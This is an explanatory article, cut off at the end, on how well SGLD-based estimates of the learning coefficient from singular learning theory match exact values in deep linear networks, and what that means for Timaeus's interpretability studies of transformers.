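# What the deep linear network test of the learning coefficient shows: the readings of advocates and skeptics of singular learning theory

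## What is the learning coefficient, and what did the deep linear network test find?

Singular learning theory (SLT), founded by Sumio Watanabe, is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" gets stricter.

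Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, and their academic collaborators estimate the learning coefficient in transformers, the networks behind language models. They read changes in it as signs of structure forming inside the network. Nobody knows the exact value for a transformer, so nobody can check those estimates directly. A theorem does give the exact value for deep linear networks (DLNs), which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared estimates with these exact values in DLNs of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement.

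### Volume near a minimum

Take a model with d parameters, written together as w. Its population loss L(w) is its average error over the whole process that generates the data. Its empirical loss L_n(w) is the error on one sample of n examples. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose population loss lies within ε of the minimum. For small ε, Watanabe showed, this volume follows the law

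V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The whole number m, the multiplicity, contributes only a slowly varying logarithmic factor, and when m = 1 the law reduces to V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Furman and Lau illustrate this with two losses in two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so the settings with loss below ε form a cross with thin arms. Its area is roughly proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the disc 10,000 times smaller but the cross only about 10 times smaller, because the region shrinks more slowly when λ is lower.

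Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, where a single parameter setting is best and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. Near that point the loss is approximately quadratic, so the region where it is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid with every axis proportional to √ε. With d parameters, the volume of this region is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Steeper curvature changes the constant of proportionality but not the exponent.

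In singular models, the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a quadratic along some directions. This degeneracy can only lower the exponent, because a smooth loss rises from its minimum no faster than some multiple of the squared distance. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε. The region's volume cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2), so λ is at most d/2.

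The learning coefficient, λ, matters to statisticians because it replaces the parameter count as the measure of a singular model's complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing regular models, includes a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. Watanabe proved that for singular models the leading penalty is λ log n, which can be far smaller.

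### The local coefficient and its estimator

One loss function can have minima that differ in how degenerate they are. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) gives the example (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Near the line, only one direction raises the loss, and the rise is quadratic, so the exponent is 1/2. Near the origin, the loss grows as the eighth power of the distance, so the region with loss below ε is roughly a disc of radius proportional to ε^(1/8). Its area is proportional to ε^(1/4), which gives an exponent of 1/4. The smaller exponent makes the origin the more degenerate minimum, although counting flat directions alone would rank the line as more degenerate.

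The local learning coefficient (LLC) at a point w\* is the exponent for a small neighbourhood of that point. The plain or "global" learning coefficient is the smallest LLC over all the optimal points, which is 1/4 in this example.

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, but an average will do instead. Suppose a sampler visits points near w\* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. If the volume below excess loss ε goes as ε^λ, then the excess losses at the visited points have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiply the average excess loss by nβ and λ comes out. With the empirical loss in place of the population loss, the estimator is

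λ̂(w\*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*)), with β = 1/log n,

where E is the average over the sampler's visits. Watanabe proved in 2013 that, with exact sampling and this choice of β, an estimator of this form is unbiased in the limit of large n.

Without a constraint, the sampler would drift to other minima, so Lau and colleagues add a quadratic pull toward w\*, with a strength γ that the user sets. This pull replaces the hard-edged neighbourhood in the definition of the LLC with a soft one. They conjecture that the exponent stays the same under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the proof to future work.

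The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves a little downhill and a little toward w\*, and adds Gaussian noise. After many steps the user discards the early part of the run and averages the loss over the rest.

Exact methods use the whole dataset at every step, then accept or reject the step by a rule that corrects numerical error. SGLD does neither, which makes it practical for large networks but removes the guarantee of unbiased sampling. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the known global convergence theorems for SGLD restrict how fast the gradient may grow far from the minimum. The loss of a DLN with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks this restriction when N exceeds 1. Mathematicians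 had already proved that the full-data version of the algorithm, without the correction step, diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. The guarantee was still missing in August 2026, when *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warned that it can be hard to tell whether a run has converged without known values to compare against.

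The estimator therefore has to be tested by experiment. Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with an exact method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, in a small nonlinear network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs. On datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples the two methods gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD needed much less computation on the large ones. This agreement supports using SGLD as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the estimates match the true coefficient. Testing that requires a network whose coefficient is already known.

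### Aoyagi's theorem and a network with eight parameters

Resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, is the general way to compute the learning coefficient exactly, but it is intractable for most networks. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi of Nihon University published the exact value for deep linear networks (DLNs) of any depth.

A deep linear network (DLN) multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so a single matrix could compute the same function, however deep the network is. The parameters are highly redundant because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the product unchanged. The set of optimal parameters is therefore large and has a complicated shape, even though the function is simple.

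The theorem takes the widths of all the layers, input and output included, and the rank r of the target matrix, meaning the number of independent directions in its output. Subtract r from each width to get that layer's excess width. A selection rule then picks out a group of the narrowest layers, or all of them when the widths are equal. In the form that Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, uses,

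λ = [r(H_in + H_out) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4.

Here H_in and H_out are the input and output widths. S is the sum of the selected excess widths, Q is the sum of their squares, and ℓ is one less than the number of selected layers. M is S/ℓ rounded up, and the rounding term a is the integer S − (M − 1)ℓ.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The network has two 2×2 matrices, W₁ and then W₂, so d = 8, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 4. All three layers count, so ℓ = 2.

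| Target rank r | Excess width of each layer | First term | Remaining terms | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 36/8 − 12/4 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/8 + 9/8 − 3/4 = 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, stated the theorem much more simply: λ is half the codimension of the set of optimal parameters. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set's largest piece.

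This version lets us check the table by hand. For a target of rank 2, W₁ can be any invertible matrix, and it determines W₂. That leaves four free dimensions out of eight, so the codimension is 4 and λ = 2. For a target of zero, W₂W₁ must be zero, which can happen in three ways. If W₁ = 0 and W₂ is free, or the reverse, the solutions form a four-dimensional family. In the third case, both matrices have rank 1 and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero. A rank-1 W₁ has three degrees of freedom and leaves two for W₂, so this family has five dimensions. Because it is the largest of the three, the codimension is 3 and λ = 1.5.

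A single 2×2 matrix is a regular model with four parameters, so λ = 4/2 = 2. Adding the second layer doubles the parameter count, but the learning coefficient stays the same for targets of rank 1 or 2 and falls for a target of zero.

### The February 2024 test

Before this test, there was little evidence that the estimator was accurate. In the first version of their paper, Lau and colleagues had compared it with true values only in low-dimensional toy models, and they said they aimed to order different minima correctly. They had also applied it to a network of 1.9 million parameters trained on handwritten digits, for which no true value was available.

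Furman and Lau randomly generated deep linear networks in six size classes. For each network, they drew the number of layers and the widths from a range, then filled the matrices with Gaussian random numbers. With probability one half, they reduced a matrix to a random lower rank so that the targets also varied in rank. They used these matrices both as the target and as the point w\*, so w\* was optimal by construction. Each dataset consisted of random inputs between −10 and 10, labeled with the network's own outputs.

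| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Training examples | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 million | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 54 |

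Furman and Lau discarded the first 90% of every run. Plotted against Aoyagi's values, the estimates lie close to the line of equality across the whole range of sizes. In practice nobody starts from a known optimum, so they also trained each network for 50,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, and repeated the test where training stopped. These estimates also agreed with Aoyagi's values, although Furman and Lau used the same data both to find each point and to estimate the LLC around it.

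Lau and colleagues, now joined by Furman and George Wang, published the current version of the test in a revision of the earlier paper at the AISTATS conference in 2025. They plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each size class but don't report its average or spread in the text. They call it "quite remarkable" that the estimator stays so accurate despite all the approximations in it.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on tuning, especially of the sampler's step size. If the step size is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out in time and the estimate is too low, while too large a step size makes the estimate too high or makes the run diverge, as happened to some of the runs in the test. Furman and Lau tuned once per size class, and the step size they chose for the largest networks is 25 times smaller than the one for the smallest. They recommend two checks that don't require knowing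 λ. The loss should level off during the run, and the acceptance rate that an exact method would have had should average between 0.9 and 0.95. But they developed this advice on DLNs, where they could look up the right answer, so the test is not a fully blind trial of the tuning procedure.

### The smallest coefficient and the measured one

Furman and Lau also pointed out a mismatch in the comparison. Aoyagi's theorem gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC over all the optimal points, while the sampler measures the LLC at one optimal point that they had drawn at random. They expected the two numbers to be close but wrote that they did not know this for certain. The 2025 version includes nearly the same caveat.

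In the network with eight parameters, the LLC at an optimal point can exceed the theorem's value. Suppose the target is zero, so that the loss is the squared size of W₂W₁. Near an optimal point where W₂ = 0 and W₁ is invertible, this equals the squared size of W₂ up to constant factors. The loss is then quadratic in four directions and flat in the other four, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2. The minimum LLC of 1.5 occurs at other optimal points, such as those where both matrices have rank 1. A perfect estimator started at the first point would return 2, which would appear a third too high when plotted against the theorem's value.

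The gap is usually proportionally smaller when the target has a higher rank. For example, suppose a network has two layers with all widths equal to 100, the target has rank 50, W₁ is invertible, and W₂ has rank 50. The argument above gives an LLC of 100²/2 = 5,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 4,687.5, a difference of about 7% that would be hard to see on the logarithmic axes of Furman and Lau's main plot.

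When the target has the highest rank that the widths allow, the gap disappears. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the optimal set is then smooth and connected, and their results imply that the LLC is the same everywhere on it. Most of the deeper networks in the test fall outside this case because of the random rank cuts.

The LLC at an optimal point can be higher than Aoyagi's value but never lower, so Hitchcock and Hoogland, who later built a benchmark with exact local values, describe the 2024 comparison as one against a lower bound. An estimate exactly on the line in Furman and Lau's plot is correct if the sampler started at one of the most degenerate points, and too low if it started anywhere else.

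## How do Timaeus and its collaborators use the result to study transformers?

Researchers at Timaeus use the deep linear network test to argue that the estimator is worth running on transformers. The test is the main evidence that the estimator is roughly accurate in a large network, although it is uncertain exactly which coefficient the sampler was measuring.

### The argument from linear networks

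SGLD isn't guaranteed to sample without bias, but in DLNs the resulting error seems to be small, even when the network is large and its set of optima is very degenerate. Transformers are also large and degenerate, and SGLD uses only losses and gradients, so it doesn't require the network to be linear. The researchers conclude that its estimates for transformers deserve some weight too.

That conclusion is an extrapolation beyond the networks Furman and Lau tested. They say the method can now be said to estimate the learning coefficient, "at least for deep linear networks". They think no one can determine whether it is accurate in nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive exact values for some of them. They still see their result as "nontrivial empirical support for deploying such methods at scale".

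They ran one consistency check on a small nonlinear network. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the previous layer's weights and biases by it changes neither the function nor the true coefficient. The estimate also stayed the same while the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they had to adjust the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the constant they had chosen.

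Timaeus described the result in similar terms in *Timaeus's First Four Months*, its progress update of February 2024. It claimed accuracy only for deep linear networks, and made the weaker claim that there was "a good chance" estimation could be "scaled usefully" to much larger nonlinear models. A year later, in *Timaeus in 2024*, Timaeus wrote that it had validated the estimator "in settings where exact values are known", without mentioning that the large networks among those settings were all linear. The limits it did state were about whether the techniques would scale to frontier models and make AI safer.

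### Watching the rank grow

An estimator that is accurate at a fixed point can still be useless for following a network through training, so Furman and Lau ran an experiment in which they already knew what should change.

When a DLN starts from very small random weights, it trains in a pattern that Jacot and colleagues described in 2021. The network stays for a while near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill, then descends quickly toward another saddle and slows again. At each new saddle, the matrix that the network computes has a higher rank. Aoyagi's exact coefficient also tends to grow with rank, so the estimate should rise.

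It did climb, and each rise coincided with a drop in the training loss. But the theorem doesn't cover saddle points, and Furman and Lau used a modified version of the estimator here, so this experiment checks only the direction of change, not the values. They also point out that the LLC isn't needed to see these changes, because the loss shows them directly, as does the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). They cite two other studies, one of them on transformers, as evidence that the LLC can reveal changes that other measures miss.

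### Stages in two small transformers

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers that acquire in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of the input to make better predictions without any change to the network's weights. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. Its input is a series of pairs (x, y), where y is a hidden linear function of x plus noise, and it has to predict y for the next x.

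They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and looked for plateaus in the resulting curve by smoothing it and computing its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the slope reached zero, or came closest to zero and was within a set tolerance. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance, but once these are fixed, finding them takes no further human judgment.

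The reason for looking at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, the Bayesian posterior concentrates around the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ nL_n(w\*) + λ(w\*) log n.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but an LLC that is lower by 10. With n data points, the posterior favors the simpler solution as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which holds up to about 9,100 data points. Beyond that, the posterior jumps to the more accurate and more complex solution, and the LLC jumps too. Stochastic gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues present the comparison as an analogy. In a later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they write that the general connection remains to be understood.

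The procedure found five stages in each network.

| Network | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
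| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts close to zero, ignoring the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many normalization weights go to zero |
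| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

The last column comes from measurements that don't involve the LLC. For the language model's first stage, Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, when the model was 0.3 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) above the best possible score. Deleting the model's information about token positions made almost no difference to the loss before that step but increased it afterwards. The model also became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens after that step.

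The induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic had described in 2022, forms over the next two stages. It lets a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predict B when A appears again. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer passes along which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer then uses this information to attend to the token that followed the earlier A, which is B. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends to the relevant token in random sequences. The scores of two first-layer heads began to rise at step 6,500, and those of two second-layer heads at step 8,500. In-context learning improved at the same time. For example, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" after it had appeared once in a passage.

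In the regression network, the average squared prediction fell to 0.1 around the end of the first stage, below the noise variance of 0.125, so the network's predictions were close to zero. The network then began to learn in context. During the two stages in which the LLC fell, it kept improving slightly on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many of its normalization weights, which rescale the signals inside the network, went to zero. With those weights at zero, many other parameters hardly affect the output, and the researchers conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

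The loss clearly shows only two of these boundaries, the regression network's at 1,000 and 40,000 steps. Statistics based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, miss three of that network's four boundaries. In five runs from different random starts, the LLC curves gave the same first four stages for the language model and the same stages, all five, for the regression network.

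The researchers drew the stage boundaries first and then searched the other measurements for changes that fit them, which is easier than predicting the changes in advance. Some of the fits are loose, since the previous-token scores, for instance, rise across two stages. The induction circuit is the most convincing case, because others had already documented it in the same kind of network. Hoogland and colleagues call for future work to establish whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. They removed the word "drives" from the title of the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), and in its abstract they call the finding "suggestive evidence" of a link.

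### What the stage study takes from the accuracy test

The first version of the study came out in the same month as Furman and Lau's paper and doesn't cite it. It justifies the method empirically, by how well the stages fit the other measurements. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training usually isn't at one. The study acknowledges that estimating the LLC during training "goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations", and the companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, calls this a "slight sleight of hand".

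The later version uses the linear network test to help with this problem. It cites the 2025 paper by Lau and colleagues for the finding that, at trained parameters, the estimator "accurately recovers the learning coefficient associated with a nearby minimum". This refers to the runs in which Furman and Lau trained each DLN before estimating its LLC, although the passage doesn't say that the networks were linear. So the citation supports using the estimator close to a minimum. For checkpoints far from any minimum, Hoogland and colleagues rely on an earlier study of small autoencoders and on the stability of their own estimates, and they call the theoretical explanation an open problem.

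### Coefficients for single heads

A single LLC for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) therefore defines versions of the LLC for parts of a network.

To get the local learning coefficient (LLC) of one attention head, Timaeus and its collaborators freeze every other weight at its trained value and apply the definition of the LLC to that head's weights alone. In practice, the sampler computes its usual step and keeps only the part that moves the chosen weights. They can also replace the training data with another dataset, such as computer code, both in the sampler's gradients and in the loss it averages. They can combine the two refinements to get an LLC for one head on one kind of data.

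Wang and colleagues applied this to the language model from the stage study. The heads' curves look alike early in training and separate later. They grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm and separately classified the heads by whether they attend to the previous token, attend to the current token, or perform induction. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly hurts the prediction of multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. The clusters matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with lower ones tended to follow simple rules.

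The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. As they had expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient than for the other.

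### The multigram circuit

The refined coefficients also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. Around step 6,500, the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They reasoned that heads in different layers might be starting to work together on complicated multigrams, displacing some of the simple ones they had memorized.

To test this, they needed to measure how much information about simple multigrams each head still held. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns, and used its output as the data for the refined coefficient. From about step 6,500, these coefficients fell relative to the ordinary ones. The first-layer multigram heads were among those with the largest relative falls. This was surprising, since removing those heads hurt multigram prediction throughout training. Wang and colleagues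 guessed that the heads had switched from predicting directly to passing information to the second layer.

The tests of this guess don't use the LLC. One first-layer head affected bracket matching at the end of training but a different set of multigrams at step 8,500. For a more direct test, they wrote sentences with nested brackets and blocked the signal from the first-layer multigram heads into one second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss, starting at the point in training where they expected the switch. With brackets that weren't nested, the same intervention had little effect by the end of training. A separate score measures how much a later head reads from the part of the network that an earlier head writes to. Between the two groups of multigram heads, this score also rose at about the expected time.

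In a section on limitations, Wang and colleagues cite Furman and Lau to show that accurate estimates are possible "in some cases where we know the true LLC". They say they can't guarantee accurate values in transformers but have reason to believe the ordering is correct, so if one head's estimate is higher than another's, they expect its true coefficient to be higher too. They don't give the reason in that section. The linear network test only partly supports this expectation, because its networks differed enormously in size, which makes them much easier to rank than equally large heads inside one network.

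### Which conclusions need an accurate value?

Researchers need only the shape of the curve to find stage boundaries. If every estimate were half the true value, the slope would still reach zero at the same steps. But an error that changes during training could create or hide a plateau. The main linear network comparison can't rule out such an error, since Furman and Lau compared values only at optimal points and at the end of training.

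The claim that the language model became simpler between steps 6,500 and 8,500 depends on two estimates being in the right order, and they differ by only 1.57. Comparing heads requires the estimates to be in the right order across different sets of weights. Comparing one head on code and on general text is more demanding, because the sampler runs on a different loss surface each time. The evidence for the multigram circuit depends least on the estimator. Wang and colleagues used the refined coefficients to decide where to look, but the evidence would hold even if every coefficient were wrong.

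The estimates are small enough to suggest caution about treating them as exact values. The ceiling for λ is half the number of parameters, or about 1.5 million, but the language model's estimate rises by only about 58 over the whole run. Nobody knows whether the true coefficient is anywhere near that low. The settings also differ from those that Watanabe's result calls for. His choice of β would make the multiplier nβ about 72,000 for a million examples, but the later version of the stage study lists about 22 for the language model. The smaller multiplier lets the sampler reach regions of much higher loss, so the estimate describes the loss surface on a coarser scale than the definition of λ does. Hoogland and colleagues made the change because the prescribed value requires very small steps and long runs.

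Accurate values matter when somebody weighs λ against another quantity. In the free energy example, halving the difference in LLC from 10 to 5 moves the switch from about 9,100 data points to about 4,200. A project in *Timaeus in 2024* also requires accurate values. Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute wanted to find theoretical limits on how far a model can be compressed, which a ranking of models by complexity wouldn't give. These limits matter because compression affects how easily a thief could copy a model's weights out of a data center.

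### Where the programme stands in 2026

By February 2025 Timaeus had run its estimators on models with billions of parameters. It reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even in large models, and that borrowing step-size rules from modern training methods made tuning easier. Consistency between runs is useful, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the runs share.

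At that time Timaeus was also developing "susceptibilities", a generalization of the LLC that measures how a model responds to small changes in its training data. Timaeus hoped to use them to find circuits and to see finer structure than a single coefficient can show. Susceptibilities depend on the same family of sampling methods as the LLC, so problems with the sampler would affect them too. The linear network test supports them only indirectly, because Aoyagi's theorem gives exact values for the learning coefficient but not for susceptibilities.

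In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit first launched as Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research. The founders include Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet, who was head of research at Timaeus. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. SLT is now one part of a wider portfolio that includes game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The founders think SLT might show when to intervene during training, but they expect to need other methods to decide what behaviour to aim for.

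## Does accuracy in linear networks carry over to transformers?

An estimator that is accurate in every deep linear network can still be wrong in a transformer. Furman and Lau conceded this in 2024, when nobody had an exact learning coefficient for any deep nonlinear network. Since then, researchers have tested the estimator more strictly in linear networks and found a few small nonlinear networks where theory predicts at least part of the answer.

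### A benchmark with exact local values

The 2024 test compared the LLC at a random optimal point with the smallest LLC anywhere. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this mismatch in a benchmark, first published in July 2025 and since revised, where they know the exact LLC at the sampler's starting point.

The test uses linear networks whose layers all have the same width, and it constructs two kinds of optimal points. "Special" points are the most degenerate ones. Each starts with the same diagonal matrix in every layer, with r ones and zeros elsewhere, where the rank r is at most half the width. A change of basis at each layer then hides this pattern without affecting the LLC. Aoyagi's formula gives the exact LLC at such a point.

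Generating a "generic" point means drawing a separate rank for each layer and shuffling the rows and columns. The LLC then depends on the ranks of all the products of consecutive layers. Computing it requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which become infeasible in larger networks.

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Layers | Width | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | Special and generic |
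| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | Special |
| 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Special |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | Special |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Special |

Each experiment used 100 networks, a million training examples and runs of 50,000 steps. Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded the first 90% of each run. They compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gives each parameter its own step size, smaller where recent gradients have been large. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum and friction to the sampler's motion.

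Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, most clearly in networks of 1 million and 10 million parameters. They also ranked the larger networks more accurately. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured this as the share of pairs of networks whose estimates were in the same order as the true values.

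In the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both generic and special points, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones. Larger steps barely helped and made more runs fail. The RMSProp and Adam versions systematically overestimated the LLC at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in the small networks, but did worse than the RMSProp and Adam versions at special points in the largest networks.

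So the direction of the error depends on both the sampler and the degeneracy of the point. This is awkward for anyone studying a transformer, because they are trying to measure that degeneracy.

### What this does to the 2024 match

Furman and Lau used plain SGLD and started it at randomly generated optima, which resemble generic points more than special ones. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points in the benchmark, which gives their result some support. But the line in their plot shows only a lower bound, so an accurate estimate at such a point should often lie above it. In the earlier example of a two-layer network of width 100, the local value was 5,000 and the theorem's value was 4,687.5. An estimate about 6% too low would have fallen on the line and looked accurate.

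The benchmark can't show how often this happened in the large networks, because above roughly 10,000 parameters it has exact values only at special points, where plain SGLD performs worst. The 2024 match is still good evidence that SGLD gets the approximate size of the coefficient right over several orders of magnitude, but weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate to within a few percent.

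### Why no theorem explains the success

The known global convergence theorems for SGLD don't cover deep linear networks, because the gradient grows too fast far from the minimum. The one-parameter loss w⁴ shows how a sampler can still work well near the minimum. With a million examples (nβ of about 72,000) and a step size of 10⁻⁷, a gradient step from any w above about 12 overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, and the next step overshoots by even more. But a typical sample lies only about 0.04 from the minimum, so a run can behave well for a very long time even though the algorithm would eventually diverge.

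In a network with millions of parameters, nobody has proved that the sampler stays in the safe region or that it explores it correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They add that a convergence theorem for a bounded parameter space wouldn't explain that success, because their experiments have no hard boundary. For the same reason, Watanabe's proof that the estimator is unbiased doesn't strictly apply.

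Newer theorems leave the problem open. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) proves that SGLD converges to a minimum of the training loss, under regularity conditions on the Hessian. It does not prove that SGLD samples correctly around a minimum, which LLC estimation requires. The result also covers only "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

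*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that when minima are degenerate, SGLD is pulled from less singular regions of the set of minima toward more singular ones, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near the more singular regions. During an estimation run, this could move the sampler away from its starting point and make its estimate too low. The drift was probably small in the benchmark, since SGLD was accurate at generic points. The theory doesn't cover networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU.

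### Tuning without an answer key

In a transformer, researchers have to choose the step size without knowing the right answer. Furman and Lau's main diagnostic is the acceptance rate that an exact method would have had, with its target range of 0.9 to 0.95. The probability of accepting a step depends on how likely the new point is compared with the old one, and on how likely the sampler would be to make the reverse move. It is close to 1 when steps are small and falls as numerical errors grow. Furman and Lau calculate it for about one step in twenty. (Their written instructions say to increase the step size when the average is below this range. By their own reasoning, it should be decreased.)

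The acceptance rate detects steps that are too large, but it will also be near 1 if the sampler hardly moves. Their other check, whether the loss levels off, helps here, but they warn that even a long, slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate of the learning coefficient. Neither check proves that the sampler has explored all the relevant directions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tried plain SGLD and the RMSProp version on a language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They estimated the LLC of individual heads during training, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The RMSProp version gave more consistent curves across step sizes, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned no estimate, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one.

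These are good reasons to prefer the RMSProp version, but they don't show that its estimates are correct. No exact value exists for these heads, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could judge the samplers only on stability and consistency. In the linear networks, the same sampler's estimates were consistently too high at generic points, and a check for consistency alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

### Nonlinear networks with known coefficients

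Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the local codimension of the set of optimal parameters, but for other models that value is only an upper bound on the LLC. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two lines, so half the codimension is 1/2, but the LLC where the lines cross is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that anyone extrapolating from linear networks must take this difference into account.

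The most direct test outside linear networks went badly for SGLD. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* presents an algorithm that finds exact coefficients for two-parameter models whose loss can be reduced to a polynomial. The test networks use the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each hidden value to a fixed power. These are the results when that power is two:

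| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
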